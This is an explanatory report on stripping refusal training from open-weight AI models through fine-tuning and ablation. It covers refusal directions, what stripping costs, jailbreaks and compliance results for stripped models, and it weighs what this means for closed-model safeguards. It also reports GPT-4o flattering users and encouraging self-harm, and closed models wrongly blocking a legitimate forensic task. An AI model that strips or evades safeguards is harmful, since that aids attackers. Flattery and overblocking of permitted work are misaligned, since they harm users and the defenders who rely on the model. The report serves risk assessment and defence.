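# Removing safeguards from open-weight AI models, and what this leaves for safeguards on closed ones

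## Open weights, refusals and three kinds of attacker

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts billions of these weights until the model produces useful output, and what the model can do depends on their final values. Weights cost a great deal to produce but little to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit) and the computing power to run it can use the model without restriction or monitoring.

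An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it only through the developer's service. Anthropic's Claude is closed. DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight, and OpenAI, whose main products are closed, has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. People often loosely call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the model. This omission hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model.

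Many users have good reasons to want open weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), they can host the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, pay only for computing, and build on something that no provider can change or withdraw. This lack of provider control also makes misuse hard to stop.

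### What a download leaves behind

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effect is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. External safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans. Whoever hosts the model controls these safeguards and can remove them. A developer may publish a filter alongside open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for a user who has a copy of the model.

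A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

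So refusal training is most of what remains, and it is weak. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific review of AI risks and safeguards, found that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse such protections. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Ablation, often called "abliteration", edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that produces refusals, without ordinary retraining. Both are forms of refusal removal, and both produce a stripped model, which has lost most of its refusals. A stripped model may keep most of its ability, since refusal training mainly changes whether a model answers, not its knowledge. Attackers can sometimes get past refusals without altering the model, as UK AISI's testers did when DeepSeek's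 V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks.

"Only" is slightly too strong, because the released weights also keep any gaps in the model's knowledge. Tse and colleagues themselves regard filtering hazardous material out of training data as one of the most durable defences available. Moonshot tried a version of this in 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from two phases of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the released model scored 81.0% on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a test version without these measures. These are Moonshot's own figures, and a model that scores 81% is still capable.

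### Novices, mid-tier groups and state programmes

Whether this matters depends on who is asking the model for help. A novice has no relevant technical training or expert team, works alone or nearly so, and has only a private person's budget. Most novices give up if weeks of effort lead nowhere. A mid-tier group is a small team with working technical skill and a modest budget. It can divide the work, rent computers, and keep at a problem for months. A state programme has professional staff, laboratories, a protected budget, and years to work on a problem.

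These three kinds of attacker lie on a continuum. RAND likewise sorts hostile cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity", which it treats as thresholds along a continuum. The top level covers operations comparable to about 1,000 specialists working for years on one target with up to $1 billion. The scale measures the ability to steal a closed model's weights rather than to misuse a model, but it gives a sense of how much attackers differ in capability. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the scale, matching five levels of protection to the same five levels of attacker and associating the third with insider threats and organised cybercrime. A mid-tier group belongs somewhere around the third level.

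A closed model's refusals were never likely to stop a state programme, which can hire people who already know what the model refuses to explain, and may be able to train its own model or steal one. The interesting cases are the mid-tier group and the novice, which differ in ways that a single ranking by "sophistication" does not show.

An attacker needs two unrelated kinds of skill. Skill in machine learning lets a group alter a model and run it. Skill in the harmful field itself, such as virology or network intrusion, lets the group use what the model produces and notice when it is wrong. A ransomware crew may know networks thoroughly but have never fine-tuned a model, while a few disaffected AI engineers might be able to strip a large model's safeguards but not know how to work in a laboratory. Tse and colleagues grade attackers on machine-learning skill and resources, but not on skill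 in the harmful field. Their four tiers are ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams capable of full fine-tuning; and actors with the means of an AI developer.

A lack of machine-learning skill is the easier shortage to overcome, because someone else can do the work. Tse and colleagues observe that once a capable team has stripped a model of its safeguards and published it, people with few resources can download it. But they also argue that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run that the danger from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. These claims are in tension, and which one applies to a given novice depends on whether the stripped model is small enough to run on hardware the novice can get, or whether someone offers it as a service.

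A good model might make up for an attacker's lack of skill in the field. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing up to late 2025, covers people without a scientific background who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. This does not mean they succeeded 4.7 times as often, and the result is for written plans, not finished experiments. But the Institute also reports internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a group without a biologist is harmless in biology.

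### A scale for skill in the field

"Working technical skill" is vague, but a scale used by the UK AI Security Institute can make it more precise. The institute grades its short hacking tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them. It used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare open and closed models.

| Level | Human experience the task calls for | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
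| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model gets five attempts at a task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the score is the average success rate. Because the levels refer to people, such as apprentices and experts, the score shows roughly whose work a model can do. UK AISI found that the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in late 2025. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task.

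The scale lets an assessor compare the model's level with the attacker's. A model that reliably solves practitioner tasks gives a novice skill that takes a person years to acquire. The same model mostly gives a group of practitioners speed and extra labor, which is useful but changes less about what they can attempt. If a closed model at this level has safeguards that hold, they therefore deny novices that skill, while practitioners mostly lose the added speed and labor.

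The expert level has only eight tasks, so each task changes a model's score by 12.5 percentage points. The labels have also shifted, and at one point the Trends Report equates apprentice level with under a year of experience. The tasks test single skills, while an actual intrusion combines many of them against active defenders. UK AISI also tests whether models can combine skills on simulated company networks, but these have no active defenders. The scale covers only hacking. In biology and chemistry, the Institute mostly compares models with PhD-level specialists, who themselves score around 40 to 50% on its question sets. This comparison is less informative about what a beginner could now do.

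### When the closed model says no

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reverse-engineer the attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the guardrails on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly blocked this as an attempted exploit, so the company used open-weight models instead.

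These defenders had a legitimate job to do, but a criminal group that a closed model refuses can also take its task to an open model, removing that model's safeguards if necessary. This is the open-weight fallback, and an assessor needs to know how much the group loses by switching.

The usual evidence for a closed model's safeguards doesn't show how much harm they prevent. A developer may report that its filters stop nearly every harmful request in testing, and the figure may be accurate, but it only measures refusals. A refusal may end an attacker's project if no open model comes close to doing the job, but it only delays the attacker by an afternoon if an open model would do the job equally well. In this report, safeguard value means how much less an attacker can achieve because of the closed model's safeguards, given the attacker's next best option.

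Regulators already reason this way about open models. In its 2024 report on open weights, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, defined their marginal risk as the risk they add relative to other existing technologies, including closed models. By that definition, an open model adds little risk when closed models already offer the same help. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that a closed model's safeguards remove little risk when open models already offer the help it refuses to give.

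An attacker's next best option may be an open model, but it may also be a textbook, a hired specialist, a closed model with laxer safeguards, or the original closed model after a jailbreak (prompts that trick it into answering). UK AISI has found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system it has tested, but the effort required varied greatly. In tests of biological misuse on two leading models, six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The same safeguards can therefore be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the attacker. A mid-tier group with a good jailbreaker may never need to fall back on an open model, while a novice may find downloading one easier than jailbreaking, or may be unable to do either.

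The answer also changes with time. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can delay the moment when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". On this view, safeguards are useful even if an open model will catch up. How useful they are depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that performs as well on the same test. The lag may not keep shrinking. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship without publishing the weights and that Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. An attacker can still fall back on any open model available at the time, including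 older ones that people have already copied.

### What an assessor has to check

Anyone judging a claim that a closed model's safeguards prevent misuse can work in steps. The order of the steps saves work because an early answer can settle the case. For instance, if removing refusals ruined a model, the cost of removing them would not matter.

1. Does refusal removal work, and how much of its ability does the stripped model keep?
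2. What does removal cost in money and time, and how much machine-learning skill does it take?
3. Can the developer of an open model make removal fail, or at least make it expensive?
4. How far does the best open model trail the closed one on the harmful task in question, as opposed to general tests?
5. Can this particular attacker run the open model, or reach a copy without refusals that someone else runs?
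6. Given all that, how much less can a mid-tier group achieve because of the closed model's safeguards, and how much less can a novice?
7. Does the estimate fit what attackers have actually been using?
8. What could developers, hosting companies or governments do that would change it?

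## Why refusals can be removed while ability remains

Refusal training comes after a language model has learned chemistry, programming and most of its other abilities, and the evidence suggests that it changes only a small part of the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety, and that these are separate from the weights that make it useful. The paper also cites work on a common form of safety training, which found that the training left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Someone who undoes this small change therefore gets a model that answers the requests it was trained to refuse.

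### One direction inside the model

As a model reads a request and writes its answer, it keeps its intermediate results in long lists of numbers, called its internal state. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, for example, each list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For instance, researchers can make a model treat false statements as true by shifting its internal state along a "truth" direction.

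Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal works in much the same way. They compared the internal states of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in those states. According to Young's summary, adding this direction to a model's state made the model refuse, and deleting the direction suppressed refusal. The direction therefore affects refusal rather than merely correlating with it.

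A two-dimensional toy example shows why removing refusal can leave the rest of the model intact. Suppose a harmful request produces a state with 3 units of useful content and 4 units of refusal, written (3, 4). The refusal direction is (0, 1). Deleting this direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it, which is the 4 units of refusal. The result is (3, 0), which still has all 3 units of useful content.

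In practice, researchers estimate the refusal direction from examples, and their estimate may lean a little towards useful content. Suppose they get (0.2, 0.98), which is off by less than 12 degrees. The part of the state along this direction is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.98 = 4.52 units. Subtracting 4.52 × (0.2, 0.98) leaves about (2.1, −0.4), which removes the refusal but also 30% of the useful content.

The loss also depends on the request. A harmless question might produce the state (3, 0), which contains no refusal, and the same tilted deletion would then leave 2.88 units of useful content, a loss of only 4%. Real models have thousands of dimensions and many successive layers, and later layers can partly compensate for a deletion, so these percentages apply only to this example. But the example gives a reason for caution about a common kind of evidence, because a stripped model that scores well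 on harmless questions may have lost more ability on harmful ones.

Removing refusals does some damage even on harmless tests. Arditi and colleagues found little change on standard benchmarks except TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on seven models. They deleted the direction found by the original method, and then one they had optimised to disturb harmless answers as little as possible.

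| Model | TruthfulQA score, unaltered | Original direction deleted | Optimised direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Across the seven models, using the optimised direction reduced the loss in TruthfulQA score by 40% on average. As the toy example suggests, a more precise deletion removes less useful content. A lower TruthfulQA score matters to an attacker, who needs true answers, but the test does not measure skill in virology or hacking.

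### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that more than one direction controls refusal. They looked for what they call cones, which are groups of directions in which every mixture of the members also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, but in models of every size, some of the directions sampled from large cones worked poorly.

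The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that do not affect each other, so that deleting one leaves the strength of the others unchanged throughout the model. Perpendicular directions do not guarantee this, because deleting one early in the computation can weaken another later on. Under a stricter test, they still found several independent directions that each controlled refusal to some extent. In the smallest Gemma model, deleting several of these together produced more compliance than deleting any one alone, which is hard to explain if they all belong to the same mechanism. However, the researchers optimised every direction towards the same set of sample answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

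In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. These include refusals of dangerous requests, but also of requests that are too vague to answer or that ask for something the model cannot do. Each category had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest.

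Yet when the researchers strengthened any one of these directions, the models refused more requests of every kind, including harmless questions. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the models cited a policy or asked for missing information. Deleting a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the vague or impossible requests.

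The dispute partly mixes two questions, how a model represents refusal and how much must be deleted to remove it. A model may represent refusal in many ways and still have something close to a single control for it. Young points out that showing refusal has several dimensions does not show that several must be deleted. The original finding, that a small edit can suppress most safety refusals, holds up well enough for an assessor's purpose. The disagreement matters more to developers trying to design refusals that survive editing. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

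The results of Joad and colleagues also imply that a stripped model may have no safeguards left even if it says it cannot book a flight or asks for more detail. An assessor who tests the model with a mix of awkward requests could count these answers as refusals and overestimate the remaining protection.

### Recognising harm without refusing

If refusal is a separate control, a model might still represent a request as harmful after someone has turned refusal off. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It found one direction that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model was about to refuse it. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

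Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two had different functions. The researchers therefore devised a task in which they should have opposite effects. They asked a model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that the word that sounds like a refusal meant the request was safe. When they strengthened the harmfulness direction on harmless requests, the model's answers began to flip from "No" to "Certainly". When they strengthened the refusal direction, the model generally kept answering "No".

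Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their internal harmfulness signal barely changed, so they still recognized harm almost as well as before. Some jailbreaks also made the models comply without changing the signal much, although persuasive rewording sometimes lowered it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, though researchers can read it well only at certain tokens. A company that hosts a model could use this signal to block harmful answers, but people who run their own copy have no reason to.

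Recognising harm requires knowledge. A model needs some idea of what a nerve agent is to recognise a question about one as dangerous, so it is not surprising that this knowledge remains when the refusals are removed.

### Safety training acts mostly on the opening words

Refusal training is shallow in its effect on a model's answers as well as on its internal state. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 from before and after safety training. They found that the training often mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

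A model writes one token at a time and chooses each based on those before it, so the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. An answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens by agreeing tends to continue as help, because safety training changes the later part of an answer much less. Training can therefore produce reliable refusals by changing little more than the opening, which leaves little for someone to reverse. Earlier work found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a company adapting an open model for customer service could lose some of them by accident.

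Safety training tends to affect only the first few tokens of a response, but this depth is not fixed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed unsafe text at each point in 200 harmful responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression after standard training was 3.3 on the study's scale, which is weak but not zero. A revised training method raised it to 9.0. Developers can therefore push the effect deeper into an answer, but the improvement concerned attacks that get past the opening words. Resisting someone who edits the weights is a different and harder test.

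### Measuring the safety gap

An assessor who hears that someone has stripped a model needs two numbers: how often it now helps, and how good the help is. FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety, has tried to combine them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge multiplied by its compliance rate:

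effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

This figure is zero for a model that always refuses, even if it has extensive knowledge, and for a model that always complies but has no knowledge. The safety gap is the figure after safeguards are removed minus the figure before.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but test knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. They scored the model on which of the four options it rated most likely, so refusals could not lower its score. To measure compliance, they wrote a separate set of openly dangerous questions, including 283 on biological weapons, and used an automatic judge to decide whether the model had helped.

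They measured five Llama 3 models from Meta, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The biology results were as follows.

| Measure | Original models | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | About 55% | Little change |
| Accuracy, 405 billion parameters | About 85% | Little change |
| Compliance with dangerous requests | Mostly under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Accuracy × compliance | Below 0.05 for most | Rises with model size |
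| Quality of answers to harmless trivia | Reference level | Typically 10 to 30 points lower after fine-tuning; about the same after ablation |

The gap widens with size because larger models know more, while nearly all the originals refuse about equally often. As a rough illustration, if every stripped model reached 95% compliance, the highest rate the researchers saw, the smallest would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. At 5% compliance, they would score about 0.03 and 0.04. Tests of the original models would therefore show almost no difference between a weak model and a strong one, although the strong one is much more dangerous once its refusals are removed.

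These figures probably understate the difference between small and large models. Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average, and the formula includes those lucky guesses. The smallest model covers 40% of the distance from 25% to a perfect score, and the largest covers 80%. By this measure, the largest model has twice the knowledge of the smallest, rather than one and a half times as much.

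The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it complied far more often than the others even before removal. It is Llama 3.3 in the paper but Llama 3.1 in the researchers' web summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025). The researchers could only fine-tune a compressed version of the largest model and could not test ablation on it, so their evidence that ablation preserves ability only covers models up to 70 billion parameters. They saw the same widening gap in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

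Dombrowski and colleagues call their formula a proxy. Multiplying the compliance and accuracy rates assumes that a model is as likely to help with the questions it understands as with those it does not. This assumption matters when compliance is middling. If accuracy and compliance are both 80%, the product is 64%, but the share of questions on which the model both helps and is right could be anywhere from 60 to 80%. The assumption hardly matters when compliance is 95% and accuracy is 85%, because the share must then lie between 80 and 85%.

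The accuracy figure is weak evidence that a thoroughly stripped model keeps the ability an attacker needs. It measures whether the model can pick the right letter on a harmless question, while an attacker needs correct written instructions on a harmful one. In the table, fine-tuning lowered the quality of written answers by 10 to 30 points while multiple-choice scores barely moved, although the loss in quality was smaller in larger models.

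A direct test would ask the model realistic dangerous questions and have specialists grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does this, and they note that publishing one could be dangerous. Hacking is easier to assess than biology because a test system can show whether an attack on it worked. Success rates on complete hacking tasks, such as those UK AISI uses, are therefore better evidence about a model with its refusals removed than a figure obtained by multiplying any two percentages.

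Developers could supply some of the missing evidence by testing their own models with the refusals removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign of such tests in what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published.

### What a count of refusals leaves out

Measuring compliance has its own problems. The simplest method is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model whose refusals have been removed may stop using those phrases but still give no help, perhaps by changing the subject or producing empty text, and a keyword search counts this as compliance. The search also counts an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then supplies everything the user asked for.

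Young gives several measures of how inaccurate such counts are. In work that compared automatic methods with human judgements, keyword matching reached an agreement score of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, scored 0.61, and the best specially trained judges scored about 0.81. In an unreviewed comparison by a practitioner, keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33.

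On 972 harmful requests, keyword counts and WildGuard agreed on average across the edited models, although Young had expected keyword counts to always make removal look more complete than it is. For individual models, the two differed by an average of 7 percentage points, in either direction. A keyword count averaged over many models may therefore be accurate even when the counts for individual models are not. Earlier research on unmodified models had found smaller differences, between 0.2 and 5.5 points, so editing a model may also make its refusals harder to count. WildGuard's own accuracy on edited models is uncertain, since nobody has checked its verdicts on them against human ones.

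Some of the research on how refusal works has the same weakness. For example, Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases. This affects their main result less, because that result is based on internal signals and on a task with two permitted answers.

### Two stripped models in a terrorism test

A pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, produced some of the highest compliance figures. Adam Hadley, who founded the organisation and directs its benchmark, described the results in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. It covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has listed. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak.

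Two of the 27 models were stripped versions of open-weight models that other people had made and published. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models refused outright 57% of the time. If the responses were spread evenly, each model received about 90 requests, so the difference between 89% and 100% is about ten responses and is not a good basis for ranking the two.

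The unstripped models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. In another 15% of all responses, the model opened with a refusal or warning and then provided the content anyway, which Hadley calls hedged compliance. This pattern fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a response. A keyword search would count such responses as refusals.

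The 89% and 100% figures are good evidence that refusal removal can be close to complete, but they do not show that the answers were correct. Hadley separates a model's willingness to help from its capability, and says that confident nonsense gives an attacker nothing. The article reports that nine of the 27 models produced accurate and usable technical content on weapons, but gives no accuracy figure for the stripped pair. The 100% figure covers only one factor in FAR.AI's formula, so it does not measure danger by itself. A small stripped model that agrees to everything may be less useful to an attacker than a large one that agrees to half.

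### When a willing model gives bad help

Several experiments have measured both compliance and competence, and the two do not rise together. Young cites a case in which deleting a single direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe security requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, coding models with their refusals removed agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

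Bypassing refusals can also reduce a model's ability. To measure this safely, one group of researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics, jailbroke them, and graded the answers as usual. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% under the most damaging attack they tried. These attacks were jailbreaks rather than edits to the weights, but the result shows that a method can bypass refusals almost completely and still produce answers of little use.

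However, a skilled group can try more than one approach and keep the least damaged version of the model. Ablation left the Llama 3 models' written answers about as good as before, and the optimised directions of Wollschläger and colleagues halved or nearly halved the drop in TruthfulQA scores in several models. Published damage figures describe particular edits, so an assessor should not assume that every attack will cause as much damage.

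### Changes that ability tests miss

A model stripped of its refusals can keep its ability and still behave differently. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in July 2026 with a task unrelated to harm. Models predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in the coming week, five times per share for each of 18 weeks. The test used Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original form and with its refusals ablated, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The originals never refused the task, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of ablation.

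On identical evidence, both stripped models predicted a rise more often than the originals, Gemma by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and Qwen by 7.4 (5.0 to 9.7). The difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market cannot explain it. All four models produced valid answers every time, and the two Qwen versions were indistinguishable on the other checks, so the stripped models had not simply become worse at following instructions. The stripped Gemma did give somewhat vaguer conditions for changing its prediction.

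The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. When the models had to write a sentence against their own decision, both stripped versions used fewer words of doubt, with a drop from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words in Qwen. None of the four models could predict share prices, so the extra optimism did not reflect greater skill.

This draft by an independent researcher covers two model families, one task and one supplier of stripped models. Fafuła registered three hypotheses in advance, and only the one about optimism held up as planned. The confidence hypothesis failed, and Fafuła did not fix the list of doubt words before the experiment, so the result based on it is exploratory. An earlier pilot gave different results because its two versions of a model had been compressed in different ways. Fafuła also had to discard and repeat one run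 after finding a formatting fault in a stripped model's files. Anyone who compares a stripped model from a public site with its original could mistake such compression differences or file faults for effects of ablation.

The result still matters to a novice, who has no specialist to check the model's claims and must judge them mostly by how sure the model sounds. If ablation makes one model sound surer and another slightly less sure, without making either more accurate, the novice cannot learn even a rough rule for how much to discount a model's confidence.

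## What removal costs and the skill it takes

In published tests since 2023, the computing needed to remove a model's refusals has cost between a few dollars and a few thousand. Researchers usually measure this computing in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one GPU, the kind of graphics chip that runs most AI models.

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on one GPU for under $200 and cut its refusals to about 1%. In 2024, Volkov removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes, also on one GPU. In May 2026, the Financial Times used an automated tool to do the same to a later Llama model. That September, Anthropic reported that it had removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a Chinese model about ten times as large as the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

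| Model | Parameters | Date | Cost or computing time | Refusals before and after | Who did it | Skill involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2023 | Under $200, one GPU | To about 1% | Lermen and colleagues | Machine-learning research |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 2024 | 30 minutes, one GPU | – | Volkov | Machine-learning research |
| Llama 3.3 | Not stated | May 2026 | Under 10 minutes, no specialist hardware | No rate given | Financial Times | Using a ready-made tool |
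| GLM-5.3 | About 700 billion | September 2026 | About 2,200 GPU-hours, $4,400 | About 90% to 3%, 2% and 12% on three tests | Anthropic | Professional team, new to the method |
| GLM-5.3, done again | About 700 billion | Estimate | About 600 GPU-hours, $1,200 | – | Anthropic's estimate | Team that has done it before |

The figures in the table are hard to compare directly. The 2023 figure is an upper limit on a budget, the 2024 figure is how long one run took, and Anthropic's $4,400 seems to cover a whole project, including any earlier failed attempts.

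### Ten minutes with an automated tool

The Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, according to its account, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The stripped model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. Working with Alice, an AI safety group, the newspaper also got modified models to respond to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

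This is good evidence of how much effort removal takes, but weaker evidence of how well it works. The newspaper gave no refusal rate, so the model may have lost nearly all its refusals or only some. The answer shows that the model complied with the request, but toxicology references print lethal doses, so it doesn't show that the model gave the user anything hard to find.

Ten minutes also seems short for a model of this size. Meta published Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which take up about 35 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Most home computers have much less graphics memory. The newspaper may have used a powerful workstation or a smaller variant of the model. An assessor can conclude that removal is quick on a suitable machine, but can't reliably estimate the time for a larger model by scaling up the ten minutes.

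The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He knows the tool best, so this shows how fast an expert can be. He also said that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 modified models, which suggests that many others can use it, although a few enthusiasts could have made most of them. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, said that removing safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person. Google did not dispute the general point and called ablation a known technical challenge for all open models.

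### Anthropic's test on GLM-5.3

Llama 3.3 with its safeguards removed is a modest threat by the standards of 2026. Anthropic tested a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, the latest from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's hacking ability to that of Anthropic's own restricted Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 uses a base model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

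The team ablated GLM-5.3 and tested the original and ablated versions on three public sets of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT). *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original refused about 90% of the requests in each set. The ablated version refused 3%, 2% and 12%, respectively. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400 in computing, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher.

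ITmedia also reports that the two versions did equally well on science tests, but the stripped version scored a few percent lower on some of the hacking tests. The toy example of a tilted deletion would predict a slightly larger loss on material close to what the model used to refuse, as seen here, but differences this small could also be chance.

A loss of a few percent would not show up on the hardest hacking tests. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build complete attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser, the original GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, luck could move that count by about 13 in either direction. A version with its safeguards removed could therefore lose a tenth of its ability at this task without a single round of testing revealing it. This uncertainty hardly helps defenders, because a model that builds 45 working attacks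 is about as dangerous as one that builds 50.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 in a simulated world where it had the chance to carry out an attack. Vonk (2026) reports 50 runs for each method in *Open weights, no brakes*. The model refused when the testers asked it outright to attack a critical system. It complied in 64% of runs when they gave it a misleading cover story, and in 92% when they tampered with its reasoning. The version with its safeguards removed complied in every run.

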